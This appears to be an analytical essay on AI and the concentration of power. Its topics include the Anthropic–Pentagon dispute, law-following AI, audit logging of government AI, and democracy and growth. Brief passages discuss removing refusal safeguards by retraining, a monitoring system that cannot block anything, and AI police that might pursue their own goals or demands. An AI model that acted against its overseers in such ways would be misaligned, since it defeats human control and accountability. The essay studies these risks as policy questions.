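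The department's argument deserves some weight for the same reason. Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, accepts in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that courts should review national security claims. But he argues that Judge Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a crucial supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. An army does need to know that its equipment will work, and Amodei accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. Since the department asked only for lawful uses, the dispute is not evidence about what either side would do if a president gave a plainly unlawful order.

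Anthropic survived the penalty. It says it lost billions of dollars in business, but it raised $81.3 billion when it listed on Nasdaq in November, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. A smaller company that depended on military contracts might have given in. Seventeen former national security officials told the appeals court that the ruling would discourage developers from adopting safeguards at all (MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*).

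The evidence so far is mixed. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that OpenAI says its own contracts with the department allow no mass domestic surveillance, no direction of autonomous weapons and no high-stakes automated decisions. If those clauses prohibit anything the law allows, the department has accepted from one company roughly what it punished another for demanding. If they only restate the law, OpenAI has given up very little. Which is true depends on the clauses' exact wording and on who interprets it.

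Employees may have more leverage than their companies. Forethought suggests that AI researchers organise around individual pledges not to work on certain uses, because researchers would be expensive to replace. Some OpenAI and Google employees have already filed a brief supporting Anthropic. Engineers who refused to build a system would provide the check that soldiers provide when they refuse to fire, but only until AI systems could do the engineering.

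### Systems that refuse unlawful orders

The most direct response is a proposal called law-following AI, in which developers would train government AI systems to obey the law and not only their instructions, so that they would refuse illegal orders. Forethought lists some unanswered questions, such as which laws the systems should follow and how they should decide whether an action would probably break one. A less ambitious version would only bar the systems from helping to overthrow the constitutional order.

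Even a rule that AI systems refuse illegal orders would be difficult to apply. South Korea's constitution allows a president to declare martial law under certain conditions, so a system receiving Yoon's orders at 11 p.m. would have had to judge whether those conditions were met. The soldiers had the same problem, but the system might get all its information from the people giving the orders. If the government's lawyers advised that the operation was legal, a cautious system might defer to them. A system that never deferred would also be dangerous, because it might refuse a lawful order in a war. An easier rule would be to refuse a few specific acts, such as stopping a legislature from meeting, whatever the lawyers advised.

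Law-following systems would also not stop a leader who changed the law first. A leader with a large enough majority could pass a statute that cancelled elections, and the systems would enforce it unless their training ranked the constitution above ordinary laws. If it did, the leader might amend the constitution too.

The developer could remove the safeguard by retraining the model, and so could a department that had its own copy and the expertise to modify it. A department without either could buy a different model. Under the Washington ruling, it might also be able to exclude a developer whose system applied a narrower reading of the law than the department did, because the majority considered the training's effect on the product and not the motive for it. Congress could prevent this by requiring the refusals in a statute, which a president couldn't repeal alone. An executive order already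 requires government AI to be truthful and ideologically neutral, but the next president could revoke it without Congress. Even a statute would be of little use unless someone outside the department could check which model the department was running.

### AI for legislatures and courts

Legislators and judges with good AI systems could read thousands of pages of procurement records in an afternoon, or test a department's claim that an operation was urgent. Forethought recommends giving them training, custom tools and technical advisers, and reviving the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress until Congress stopped funding it in 1995.

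As that example suggests, a legislature may neglect its own tools without any pressure from the executive, but the executive could take them away too. In August 2025 Anthropic agreed to supply Claude to all three branches of the federal government through the General Services Administration, an executive agency. An agency that arranges a purchase for Congress and the courts can also end it, so those branches would be safer with their own contracts and more than one supplier. The supplier is a risk as well, since a company that sold to all three branches could favour its biggest customer.

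Lawmakers with the same AI systems as the executive still wouldn't have the same information. Even the best system can't analyse a classified programme if it has no data on it. Better tools are therefore most useful to committees that already have a legal right to see the records.

### Logs and audits

AI systems could be easier to supervise than people, because they can record every instruction and action automatically. Forethought proposes a legal duty to log government use of AI and preserve the logs as federal records. Other AI systems would search the logs and report anything suspicious to a congressional committee or to a body like the court that reviews intelligence surveillance in secret. Forethought also wants to make it safer for officials in national security agencies to take concerns to Congress. Such logs might have helped in the Anthropic dispute, because an auditor could have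 told the company whether the department was keeping to the terms without revealing any secrets.

The version of Claude built for national security customers already records a risk score for each prompt. These scores might help Anthropic enforce its terms, but Anthropic can't see them, and the monitoring system can't block anything.

An audit therefore protects people only if the auditor is independent of those using the system. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, the officials who investigate waste and abuse inside federal departments. A judge ruled eight months later that he had broken the law, but didn't reinstate them. The Government Accountability Office is better protected because it works for Congress and a president can't dismiss its head on his own. Forethought proposes expanding the office's capacity to audit AI in national security agencies. The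 executive could still obstruct these audits by classifying the logs or handing them over late, and Congress would then have to threaten the agency's budget to get them. An opposition majority would have an obvious reason to do that, but a majority from the president's own party might prefer not to see what the logs contain.

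## Do citizens keep their political influence when their work is no longer needed?

Constitutional checks depend partly on voters, who can remove a congressional majority that refuses to investigate abuses. People can vote without having a job, but most poor people gained the vote only within the past 200 years. If rulers granted it because they needed or feared the poor, automation could remove that reason.

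### Why elites extended the vote

In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, the economists Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argue that rich elites let the poor vote, even though the poor would probably vote for higher taxes, because the elites feared revolution and had no other believable way to prevent it.

In their model, a small elite sets taxes. The poor majority can revolt and take over the economy's capital, though the fighting destroys part of it. In most years the poor are too disorganised to revolt, but occasionally a crisis gives them an opening. The elite can then either pay them off or give them the vote.

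The poor have little reason to trust the elite's offer to pay them off. Suppose they have a chance to revolt one year in ten, and the elite promises each poor family $20 a year. The elite has no reason to keep paying once the danger has passed, so over ten years a family should expect about $20 instead of $200. If the poor could gain more by revolting now, they will. Giving them the vote solves this problem, because the poor majority then sets the tax rate every year. The model assumes that the elite can't take the vote back.

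The elite can avoid extending the vote if the poor are very well organised. When the poor threaten revolt almost every year, the elite has to keep its promises of redistribution, which makes those promises credible. Acemoglu and Robinson think this explains why Germany, which had Europe's largest socialist party, built a welfare state while its elite kept political control. Citizens can therefore receive a generous income from their government without gaining any power.

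Most of the evidence comes from Britain. When the prime minister, Earl Grey, introduced electoral reform in 1831 after two decades of riots, he said his aim was "to prevent the necessity of revolution". Further extensions of the vote in 1867 and 1884 also followed unrest. Taxes rose from 8% of national product in 1867 to 19% in 1927, although the First World War probably explains some of that.

Acemoglu and Robinson accept that changing values, competition between parties and pressure from the middle class probably contributed too, especially to women's suffrage. Women's suffrage gives some reason for hope, because if women gained the vote mostly without threatening a revolution, citizens might also keep it without being able to threaten one.

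Voting gives citizens less influence if the rich can avoid tax. In the model, capital earns A in the taxable economy and B in a form the government can't tax, so voters never set the tax rate above (A − B)/A. If A is $10 and B is $6, voters can take up to 40%. If owners could earn $9 by moving their machines to a tax haven, voters could take only 10%, even if their right to vote were secure.

### When a revolt can't succeed

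In a simpler version of the model, which Acemoglu (2024) uses for teaching in *Political Economy Lectures 8 and 9*, citizens gain from a revolt when the elite's share of income is larger than the share of output that the revolt destroys. If the elite receives $60 of every $100 and a revolt destroys $30, revolting raises the citizens' income from $40 to $70.

This version assumes that every revolt succeeds. The extension below adds a chance of failure. It is only an illustration and not part of Acemoglu and Robinson's work. If failed rebels lose everything, revolt pays when

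p(1 − d) > 1 − θ

where p is the chance of success, d is the share of output destroyed and θ is the elite's share of income. With d at 30%, the results are:

| Chance of success | Citizens' expected income from revolt, out of $100 | Revolt pays if the elite takes more than |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $70 | 30% |
| 80% | $56 | 44% |
| 50% | $35 | 65% |
| 10% | $7 | 93% |
| 1% | $0.70 | 99.3% |

An elite that takes a 60% share has to make concessions if a revolt has an 80% chance of success. If automated policing cuts that chance to 10%, the elite can stop making concessions and raise its share to 93%. *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy*, a later book by Acemoglu and Robinson, similarly argues that elites may have to create democracy when repression is costly enough. Facial recognition cameras and drones that never refuse an order would make repression cheaper.

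Unemployment, however, increases the threat of revolt. In *A Theory of Political Transitions*, Acemoglu and Robinson describe revolt as most threatening when the poor have little to lose by it, for example in a recession. People whom machines had permanently replaced would have even less to lose. In the table, an elite that took 95% would face a revolt even if the revolt had only a 10% chance of success. Automated policing therefore removes the threat only if it almost never fails or if the elite leaves people something to lose. A modest basic income combined with heavy surveillance might be the cheapest way to stay in power.

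The illustration probably exaggerates how willing people are to revolt, because it treats millions of citizens as one decision-maker. Real people are tempted to let others take the risk, and surveillance makes it harder for them to organise. The illustration also applies more to autocracies than to democracies, because an elite in a democracy would first have to take the vote away, which would require either public consent or a coup.

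### Paying a few supporters or satisfying millions

Citizens can also influence a government that does not fear revolution, because its leader may need their support to stay in office. Goldstein and Salib explain this with selectorate theory, which the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three colleagues set out in 2003. The selectorate is everyone with a role in choosing the leader, and the winning coalition is the part of it whose support is enough to keep the leader in power.

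A leader with $1 billion to spend in a country of 10 million people can give $1 million each to 1,000 generals and officials if he needs only their support. If he needs the support of 3 million voters, the same money comes to about $333 each, and they would prefer a clean water system that costs $1 billion and is worth $1,000 to every resident. Leaders who need many supporters therefore tend to provide public goods, which benefit everyone, while leaders who need few buy their loyalty with private payments.

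This argument doesn't depend on voters having jobs. Pensioners are some evidence for it. Social Security and Medicare, which mainly support retired Americans, account for about a third of federal spending, and politicians are reluctant to cut them. But most pensioners earned these benefits by working, and other people's work still pays for them. A country where almost nobody works would be a much harder test of the argument.

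The theory is less encouraging about autocracies. If machines replaced most soldiers and officials, the leader in the example might need ten supporters instead of 1,000 and would have even less reason to spend money on anyone else.

### The intelligence curse

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) predicts that AI will weaken governments' and companies' incentives to invest in people. Governments now build schools and roads partly because healthier and better-educated workers pay more tax. If AI companies provided most tax revenue, this spending would no longer bring a return. Drago and Laine accept that parents would still want human teachers, but doubt that governments would have a reason to pay for them.

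They compare AI to oil, which can make rulers rich without the help of most citizens. They expect AI's effect to be stronger because a country can't run out of it and it could replace the people who run the industry, the army and the civil service. They suggest watching where governments get their money. Company taxes provided 11.5% of government revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, whereas oil provides about 30% in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia.

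The argument has a gap when applied to democracies. Because parents vote, a politician can have a good reason to fund a school even if it never raises tax revenue. Drago and Laine partly accept this, since they count good democratic institutions as one of two main ways to escape the curse. The other is to keep human work at the centre of the economy, which full automation would rule out.

### Gradual disempowerment

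*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose their influence without anyone planning it. People steer society deliberately when they vote or boycott a company, but they also steer it without trying, because society depends on them. States, for example, need taxpayers, soldiers and police officers, as well as people to interpret the law, who can use their judgement when a rule would produce an absurd or cruel result. The paper suggests that this dependence may matter more than deliberate action, and that it is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

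AI could make the state less dependent on its citizens while making it more efficient. Ministers might first ask an AI system for advice on a bill, then let it draft the bill, and eventually rely on it to explain what the law means. Each step could save money or help the country keep up with its rivals. Citizens would still vote, and might well be richer and safer, but their votes would affect less and less of what the government did.

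Redistribution might not solve the problem. A government has a reason to keep a woman productive and cooperative if she pays $10,000 a year in tax, but if it pays her $30,000 a year instead, it can threaten to stop. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that using the state to protect people's incomes makes them more dependent on it just as the state's reasons to treat them well are weakening. Carvalho imagines elites also undoing twentieth-century reforms such as public education, though he treats this as part of an unlikely worst case.

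These arguments identify incentives well, but they don't show how strong the incentives would be compared with elections, laws and habit. They may also underestimate resistance. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that such scenarios generally assume uninterrupted progress in AI while people gradually lose power. Mass unemployment could easily interrupt that progress, since voters might elect a government that restricted automation. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that countries that restricted automation would fall behind the others.

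### Are AI-funded states like oil states?

Oil states haven't all treated their citizens alike. Drago and Laine quote a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Both countries had been autocracies for decades, and from 1995 to 2014 each received a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources. Between 1971 and 2010, child mortality in Oman fell from 159 to 9 deaths per 1,000 births, while infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109.

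Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers build welfare states when they face a credible threat of revolt. Oman's sultan was fighting a rebellion in the province of Dhofar when he began to expand public services. This fits Acemoglu and Robinson's model quite well, since the sultan shared the money without giving up power. It is a bad sign for citizens of autocracies with automated police, because it suggests that Oman's rulers were generous in response to a threat that AI could remove.

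Norway is the usual example of a country that escaped the resource curse, the tendency of resource-rich countries to have worse governments and poorer citizens. Its oil fund is worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per person. Norway was already a stable democracy with an honest civil service when it found oil. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but fairly strong democracies did not. A long history of democracy doesn't guarantee protection, however. Venezuela was a democracy for four decades before its government began dismantling the checks on its power.

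Researchers also disagree about how widely the resource curse applies. In 2011 Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over long periods and found that oil didn't usually make them more autocratic. Jørgen Andersen and Michael Ross replied in 2014 that the harm appeared mainly after the 1970s, when many governments took control of their oil from foreign companies. If they are right, the harm depends as much on who owns the oil as on having it.

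The theory of rentier states, which live on income from a resource instead of taxes on their citizens, comes partly from the economist Hazem Beblawi. He applied it to states that get most of their money from abroad and need only a few people to collect it. Goldstein and Salib make a similar point about AI. But a government that taxed privately owned AI would still depend on the owners, who could refuse to pay or threaten to stop production. If redistribution helped ordinary people buy shares in AI companies, the government would depend on millions of owners.

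This is a good reason to be wary of state ownership, but it is less reassuring if a few people own most of the AI. The government would then depend on only those few citizens. Large AI companies also sell abroad, so part of the tax they paid would resemble an oil state's foreign income.

Norway isn't a full test either. About 70% of its government's revenue comes from sources other than oil, including taxes on workers, so the government has never stopped needing them. The research on oil gives some reason to think that established democracies can handle a windfall, but we can't infer from it what would happen if the windfall also replaced the workforce.

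### Goldstein and Salib's defence of democracy

Goldstein and Salib expect most of the reasons for having a democracy to survive AI or become more important. They concede that one may weaken. Elections can pool the judgement of millions of people, but this would add less if new technology made individual predictions very accurate.

Goldstein and Salib's main argument comes from selectorate theory. A leader who needs a majority has to offer that majority something, wherever the government's money comes from. Even if one private company owned all AI labour, voters could elect a government that taxed, regulated or expropriated it. This might slow growth, but most voters would still gain. Goldstein and Salib consider the arrangement stable because the owners would always be a small minority, and they note that democracies have long taxed their highest earners heavily.

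They also suspect that governments would still have something to fear from their citizens. Technology may improve surveillance, but it could also give ordinary people access to powerful weapons. In the illustration above, though, such weapons might not restore the threat of revolt. If they raised the chance of success from 10% to 50% but also raised the share of output destroyed from 30% to 90%, citizens' expected income from revolting would fall from $7 to $5. A small group might still use the weapons out of anger. Governments would probably respond with more surveillance, which would make ordinary protest harder.

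Goldstein and Salib add that AI police might have goals of their own, so a dictator couldn't count on their obedience. AI police with little wealth might even demand redistribution. That could restrain a dictator, but the AI systems would have no obvious reason to share with humans what they won.

The argument about correcting mistakes is stronger. Voters can remove a government when things go badly, even if they don't know which policy is best. This would be more valuable than it is today, because nobody knows which policies will suit an economy run by machines, and a dictator with a much longer lifespan could keep a bad policy for centuries. However, voters have to notice that something is wrong. In the milder future that Kulveit and colleagues describe, incomes rise and crime falls while people's influence shrinks, so voters may see no reason to remove anyone.

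Finally, democracy helps people with conflicting values compromise. Goldstein and Salib expect this to become more useful if future societies include AI systems and people with enhanced minds, because their aims might differ more than those of today's voters.

### Does the defence assume its conclusion?

Selectorate theory predicts what leaders do when they need the support of a majority, but they may not need it after transformative AI. A president who could use automated police to ignore an election result would have a tiny winning coalition, whatever the constitution required. A company that owned all AI labour might also run the systems that count votes, collect taxes and advise legislators. Voters would still have the right to expropriate the company, but they would have to do so through institutions that depended on it.

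Goldstein and Salib reply that separated powers, individual rights and regular elections exist to prevent anyone from becoming so dominant. They also doubt that groups with different interests would agree to hand over that much power. But a company or president could gain that power without any agreement, through many small decisions that each seemed sensible.

Voters may also give up democracy themselves. Dorrell, in *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?*, notes that German unemployment was just over 30% in 1933, the year Hitler took power. Unemployment can't be the whole explanation, since it reached about 25% in the United States that year and American democracy survived. But the German case does suggest that the transition to a fully automated economy could be dangerous, even if such an economy would eventually suit democracy well.

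Still, Goldstein and Salib's argument shows that people don't lose their influence merely because they have stopped working, as long as elections continue to decide who governs. Losing their jobs is dangerous mainly because it removes one of the protections for elections, so a country would be wise to strengthen the others while it still needs its workers.

### AI voters

Democracies would also have to decide whether AI systems can vote. Goldstein and Salib think markets could absorb large numbers of AI participants, but elections couldn't under the present rules. People are costly to raise and often disagree with their parents, whereas a developer could copy an AI system cheaply and choose its opinions. If AI systems could vote in a country with 100 million human voters, someone running 101 million loyal copies would win every election. At $10 each, the copies would cost about $1 billion.

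Goldstein and Salib suggest denying the vote to AI systems that simply do what a particular person wants, since that person already has a vote. For AI systems with preferences of their own, a country could limit how many copies of them anyone can make, require the copies to vary in their political views, or cap the total share of votes that AI systems cast. They think many of these rules would have to be in the constitution, so that a temporary majority couldn't change them.

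Even a low cap on AI systems' share of the vote would leave them with a lot of influence if they all voted the same way. With 10% of the vote, they could have reversed the popular vote in every American presidential election since 1988. Denying them the vote altogether would be safer for humans, but it might be unjust if AI systems turned out to have interests that deserve protection. Goldstein and Salib leave that question open.

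### What political pressure has achieved so far

Workers have won some binding limits on automation by striking. Dorrell describes how Hollywood screenwriters struck for nearly five months in 2023 and won contractual protection against the use of AI. American dockworkers, who had demanded a total ban on some kinds of automation, won protection against fully automated equipment. Both groups succeeded because employers still needed their work.

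State AI laws are more relevant to a future without work because legislators passed them without a strike. California's law on advanced AI, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish safety plans, report serious incidents and protect employees who raise concerns. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

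These laws are binding but modest. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, but the main duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, so each fine is less than 0.2% of that revenue. California's governor vetoed a stricter bill in 2024, and New York's governor negotiated lower fines before signing. Both laws concern safety and disclosure, so they don't limit how powerful an AI company can become or guarantee anyone an income.

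The federal government has tried to stop states from going further. A 2025 budget bill included a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, but the Senate voted 99–1 in July to remove it. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. He can't repeal these laws by executive order, so their survival depends on judges and Congress.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, by contrast, is a promise that no court can enforce, though Trump called it "morally binding". He and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it in September 2026. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Acemoglu and Robinson's model suggests that companies have more reason to keep such a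 promise while the public is alarmed than after the alarm fades. The accord could still be useful if the auditors found problems that persuaded legislators to pass a binding law.

AI companies and their investors are also trying to influence who writes those laws. Leading the Future, a campaign group backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million. It opposes having different AI rules in each state, and its first declared target was Alex Bores, a sponsor of the RAISE Act who was running for Congress. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports stronger regulation. Voters may benefit while AI companies disagree, but most of the industry's money could end up on the same side of a question such as a special tax on AI profits.

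It is hard to infer voters' views on AI from the November 2026 midterm elections, because voters were also judging candidates on prices, immigration and the president. The state votes on taxing the rich tested support for redistribution more directly, with mixed results. Washington's voters kept their tax, while California's rejected theirs. Most Californians still live on wages, so their vote doesn't refute Goldstein and Salib's prediction that voters will demand redistribution once AI replaces most workers. But if voters wait until they need such a tax, its opponents may have even more money to spend against it than they had in California.

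## Do countries that resist centralisation grow more slowly?

Wei Dai's argument depends on the claim that countries that keep power dispersed will fall behind countries that don't. This could happen even if their growth rates differed only slightly. If two economies start equal and one grows by 3% a year and the other by 2%, the slower one is 22% smaller after 25 years and 62% smaller after a century.

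A one-off loss is much less serious. If a country breaks up a monopoly and becomes 2% less efficient but still grows by 3% a year, it stays 2% behind indefinitely. Dai's argument therefore works only if dispersal lowers the growth rate or causes a very large one-off loss.

### Three policies

Resisting centralisation can mean limiting who controls AI, slowing its deployment or taxing its gains. A country can do any of these without the others. It could make its leading developer license its model to competitors, as AT&T once had to license its patents, and let everyone use the technology immediately. This would disperse ownership and might even speed up adoption. Another country could ban AI from hospitals and courts but let one company control it everywhere else, which would slow growth and hardly disperse power.

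Dai's argument is mainly about control. A country that limits control loses economies of scale, because several developers each pay to train a model and can't coordinate as closely as copies that answer to one chief executive. Slowing deployment reduces growth more directly, because the country goes without output that AI could have produced. Local vetoes on construction also slow deployment, because AI can't do much work in a country that won't build data centres and power stations. Taxes on the gains may drive capital abroad or lead its owners to invest less.

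Dispersal can also help growth. Competitors have to keep improving, and if they try different methods, one bad decision doesn't hold back the whole country. People also invest more readily if no ruler or monopolist can seize what they build. How secure they are depends on how a country disperses wealth. A moderate tax announced years in advance leaves property fairly secure, but expropriation, which Goldstein and Salib think voters could fall back on, does not.

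### Democracy and growth

Nobody has measured how control of AI affects growth, because no economy runs on AI yet. The closest thing economists have studied across many countries is democracy, which disperses political power. *Democracy Does Cause Growth* (Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues, 2019) follows 175 countries from 1960 to 2010. Its measure of democracy combines several ratings to remove errors in any one of them, and records 122 transitions to democracy and 71 reversals.

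Comparing growth before and after a transition would be misleading, because dictatorships often fall during recessions and economies tend to recover from recessions anyway. The main method therefore predicts each country's output from its own recent past, then checks whether democracies do better than predicted:

y(t) = βD(t) + γ₁y(t−1) + γ₂y(t−2) + γ₃y(t−3) + γ₄y(t−4) + country effect + year effect + error

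Here y(t) is the logarithm of GDP per person in year t, and D(t) is 1 if the country is a democracy that year and 0 if it isn't. The country effect covers lasting differences such as geography, and the year effect covers worldwide events such as an oil shock. The immediate gain from democracy, β, is about 0.8%. The four γs add up to 0.963, so most of each year's gain carries over into the next, and the eventual gain is β/(1 − 0.963), or about 21%.

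Acemoglu and colleagues checked this result in two other ways. First, they compared countries that became democracies with autocracies whose output had followed a similar path, and found a gain of 20% to 25%. Second, they used the regional waves in which democracy spreads, because events in neighbouring countries help predict a transition regardless of how the country's own economy is doing. This method gave a gain of about 25% after 25 years. A gain of 20% over 25 years adds about 0.7 percentage points to yearly growth, though the researchers treat it as an increase in the level of income, not as permanently faster growth.

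The long-run figure is sensitive to how much of each gain carries over. If the γs added up to 0.93 instead of 0.963, the same immediate gain would eventually grow to only 11%. *The Output Convergence Debate Revisited* (2026), which lets output behave differently in different countries, gives similar point estimates for the immediate gain, but these don't settle how much of it carries over. Chen, Chernozhukov and Fernández-Val (2019), in *Mastering Panel 'Metrics*, corrected the original methods for statistical bias and found a substantially larger long-run effect.

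Other economists have found a smaller effect or none. Eberhardt (2022), in *Democracy, growth, heterogeneity, and robustness*, let the effect of democracy vary by country and found an average gain of about 10%. He also found that the result based on regional waves lost statistical significance once he dropped between 3% and 7% of the observations, while his own result held until he had dropped about a third.

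Ruiz Pozuelo, Slipowitz and Vuletin (2016), in *Democracy Does Not Cause Growth*, asked 165 experts why particular countries had become democratic. Economic turmoil was among the main causes of about 30% of the transitions. In those cases, average annual growth rose from −2.0% before the transition to −0.8% after it. In the other 70%, it fell from 0.8% to 0.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. They conclude that the apparent benefit of democracy is recovery from a crisis. They were responding to an earlier version of the Acemoglu study, which tries to account for such recoveries by controlling for recent output. That works only if countries that democratise in a crisis would have recovered in the usual way without democratising.

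*Democracy and Growth in the 21st Century* (2021) has the most worrying result for democracies: they grew more slowly than autocracies after 2000, though not in the 1980s and 1990s. It argues that democracy caused the slower growth, through lower investment and less trade. To separate cause from correlation, it uses factors such as the death rates of European settlers in the colonies, which influenced the institutions they built. But places that were deadly for settlers may have grown differently for other reasons, such as disease, so the causal claim is less secure than the correlation.

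*Does democracy cause growth* (2019), a review that pools earlier research, reports a positive effect about a third as strong as that of human capital, meaning people's education and skills, and finds that the effect varies between regions and decades. Democracy probably helped growth a little in the late twentieth century, and there is little sign that it was a serious handicap then, though it may have become one since. None of this research measures economic centralisation, since a country with free elections counts as a democracy even if one company dominates every industry.

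### The Soviet Union, Japan and the limits of catching up

The Oxford economist Carl Benedikt Frey argues in *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI’s Promise* (2025) that centralised control suits countries that are catching up, because a bureaucracy can copy technology that already works elsewhere and put a lot of resources into it. At the frontier, nobody knows what will work, so a country does better if many people can try different things.

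The Soviet economy grew by roughly 5% a year in the 1950s, according to Western estimates, and the American economist Paul Samuelson predicted that it would overtake the United States. By the early 1980s Soviet growth had fallen to about 2%. Frey's explanation is that planners could manage standardised production but struggled when technology became uncertain, because they had no benchmarks for judging a factory's performance. Nikita Khrushchev tried to build a Soviet Silicon Valley at Zelenograd, near Moscow. Zelenograd had plenty of scientific talent, but government officials directed all its research, whereas Californian inventors could leave for another start-up if their employer rejected an idea.

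The economists William Easterly and Stanley Fischer emphasised a different cause in 1995. The Soviet Union kept investing heavily, but machines were a poor substitute for workers, whose numbers grew slowly, so each additional machine added less to output than the one before. Both explanations could be true, but they have very different implications for an economy in which machines do the work.

Frey sees the same pattern in Japan, which had private companies and elections. By 1980 Japanese car workers were 17% more productive than American ones, thanks to close coordination between manufacturers and their suppliers. About two-thirds of Japanese research went into better ways of making things, while American companies put more into new products. Then software became more important than hardware. American competition authorities had pushed IBM to sell its software separately and had broken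 up AT&T, which left room for start-ups. In Japan, established business groups crowded start-ups out. If Frey is right, limiting how much of the technology any one company controlled made the American economy grow faster.

This is a plausible reading of a few cases, but other causes contributed too. Japan's slowdown also followed the collapse of an enormous bubble in property and share prices. Frey himself points out that China and the Soviet Union both grew quickly for decades without secure private property, so this benefit of dispersal isn't essential to a country that is catching up.

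Later results have weakened Frey's evidence about AI. He wrote that language models had become 10,000 times larger between 2019 and 2024 but still scored only about 5% on ARC, a test of abstract reasoning, while leaner methods scored over 20%. In July 2026 ARC Prize, which runs the test, verified that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had scored 97.5% on the original version. In April 2026 Frey still argued, in the World Economic Forum's *An Oxford professor on AI’s potential for humanity* (2026), that AI's "era of scaling" was ending. The higher scores owe a lot to new training methods as well as size, so they don't refute his view that progress needs exploration, but a few very well-funded companies did much of that exploration.

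### Which of these findings depend on human workers?

*Will AI Produce the Next Great Divergence?* (Nagar and Eaves, 2026) retells an example from Acemoglu and Robinson. The Black Death killed 30% to 50% of Europe's people in the fourteenth century and made workers scarce. Lords in eastern Europe used their power to hold down wages, and serfdom grew stronger. Lords in the west did not, which weakened feudalism and helped a modern economy to develop. The west, where power was more dispersed, did better in the long run, but because labour had become scarce. AI would make labour abundant, so workers can take little comfort from the example.

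Much of democracy's measured benefit also came through better education and health. In the main estimates by Acemoglu and colleagues, secondary-school enrolment was nearly a fifth higher and child mortality about a fifth lower 25 years after a transition to democracy than they would otherwise have been. Democracy also helped growth more in countries where more people had been to secondary school. If machines did all the work, schools and clinics would still benefit the people who used them, but they would no longer add much to output.

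Democracies also carried out more economic reforms and seemed to invest more, and both could still matter after automation. Investment would matter most, so the later finding that democracies now invest less is more worrying. Acemoglu and colleagues found no evidence that democracy increased the output a country got from given amounts of labour and capital. This weakens the case for expecting dispersed power to win through innovation. However, most countries in the study were far from the technological frontier, and Frey wouldn't expect dispersed power to help such countries much.

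The Soviet example is less reassuring if Easterly and Fischer are right. Adding machines raises output far more when they can easily replace workers, as in the earlier example of machines and wages. A dictator who forced through huge investment in an automated economy might therefore avoid the diminishing returns that slowed the Soviet Union.

Frey's argument would only partly hold under automation. Engineers who carry practical knowledge from one company to another would matter less if AI systems could copy that knowledge. But somebody would still have to choose which ideas deserve more money, and a central authority that chose badly would have no competitor to reveal the mistake. This is close to Hayek's case against planning. Frey adds that a language model trained in 1633 would have reproduced the belief that the sun goes round the Earth. A million AI researchers copied from one model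 could have the same blind spot, and a country with several independent developers would be more likely to notice it.

Automation could also turn one-off losses into slower growth. If machines build more machines, an economy's growth rate depends on how much it reinvests and how much each investment produces. A 10% loss of efficiency might then reduce growth from 30% a year to 27%. Starting from the same size, the less efficient economy would be 44% smaller after 25 years. Any efficiency gained from competition would compound in the same way.

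### Could autocracies outgrow democracies after AGI?

Philip Trammell discussed this question on a Forethought podcast, along with why poor countries might stop catching up with rich ones. His essay with Patel suggests one way an autocracy could pull ahead. They argue that families who reinvest more of their income would end up far richer than families who spend it, and the same could be true of countries.

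A model in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) gives a rough idea of the size of this effect. In the model, an economy can build AI workers the same way it builds machines. If replacing one human worker takes $15,000 of computing, an economy that saves 20% of its output grows by about 30% a year. Growth is proportional to saving if depreciation is negligible, so an economy that saves 40% grows by about 60% a year. If both economies start at the same size, the second is about eight times as large as the first after ten years.

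An autocrat can force people to consume less, as Soviet planners did, but this power is worth less when growth is very fast, because voters might well choose to save as much without being forced. People in the high-saving country begin by consuming 60% of output instead of 80%, which is a quarter less, but their consumption overtakes the other country's in under 18 months. If the growth rates were 4% and 2%, this would take about 15 years, and voters might not be willing to wait.

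This assumes that voters expect to share the returns. People who owned no machines and received no transfers would have no reason to give up a quarter of their consumption, and might vote for higher spending instead. Spreading ownership of capital widely could therefore help a democracy keep up.

Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?* considers whether authoritarian regimes could lose the race to AGI but still achieve industrial dominance. It describes three phases of industrial growth, in which AI first directs human workers, then robots build more robots without help, and finally machines manufacture goods with atomic precision. In every phase, a country would need land, energy and factories as well as good software. An autocrat can demolish a village to build a power station, whereas a democracy usually has to hold hearings and deal with lawsuits. Democracies can pass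 laws to speed this up, but a government that does so may lose the votes of people living nearby.

Autocracies can also misdirect effort and money. Frey reports that in China, officials judged on patent counts flooded the registries with low-value filings, and companies without firm legal protection spend money that could have gone to research on political alliances. But he describes private companies such as the AI developer DeepSeek as highly innovative. An autocracy that left such companies alone while pushing through the power stations they need could be a much stronger competitor than the Soviet Union was.

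### Regulation as a brake

Erdil and Besiroglu define explosive growth as world output rising by more than 30% in a year, and they think there is about an even chance of it happening by 2100. Regulation is one of nine objections they consider, but they think it is unlikely to prevent explosive growth, because governments would have to cooperate for decades to restrain AI while each had strong economic and military reasons not to.

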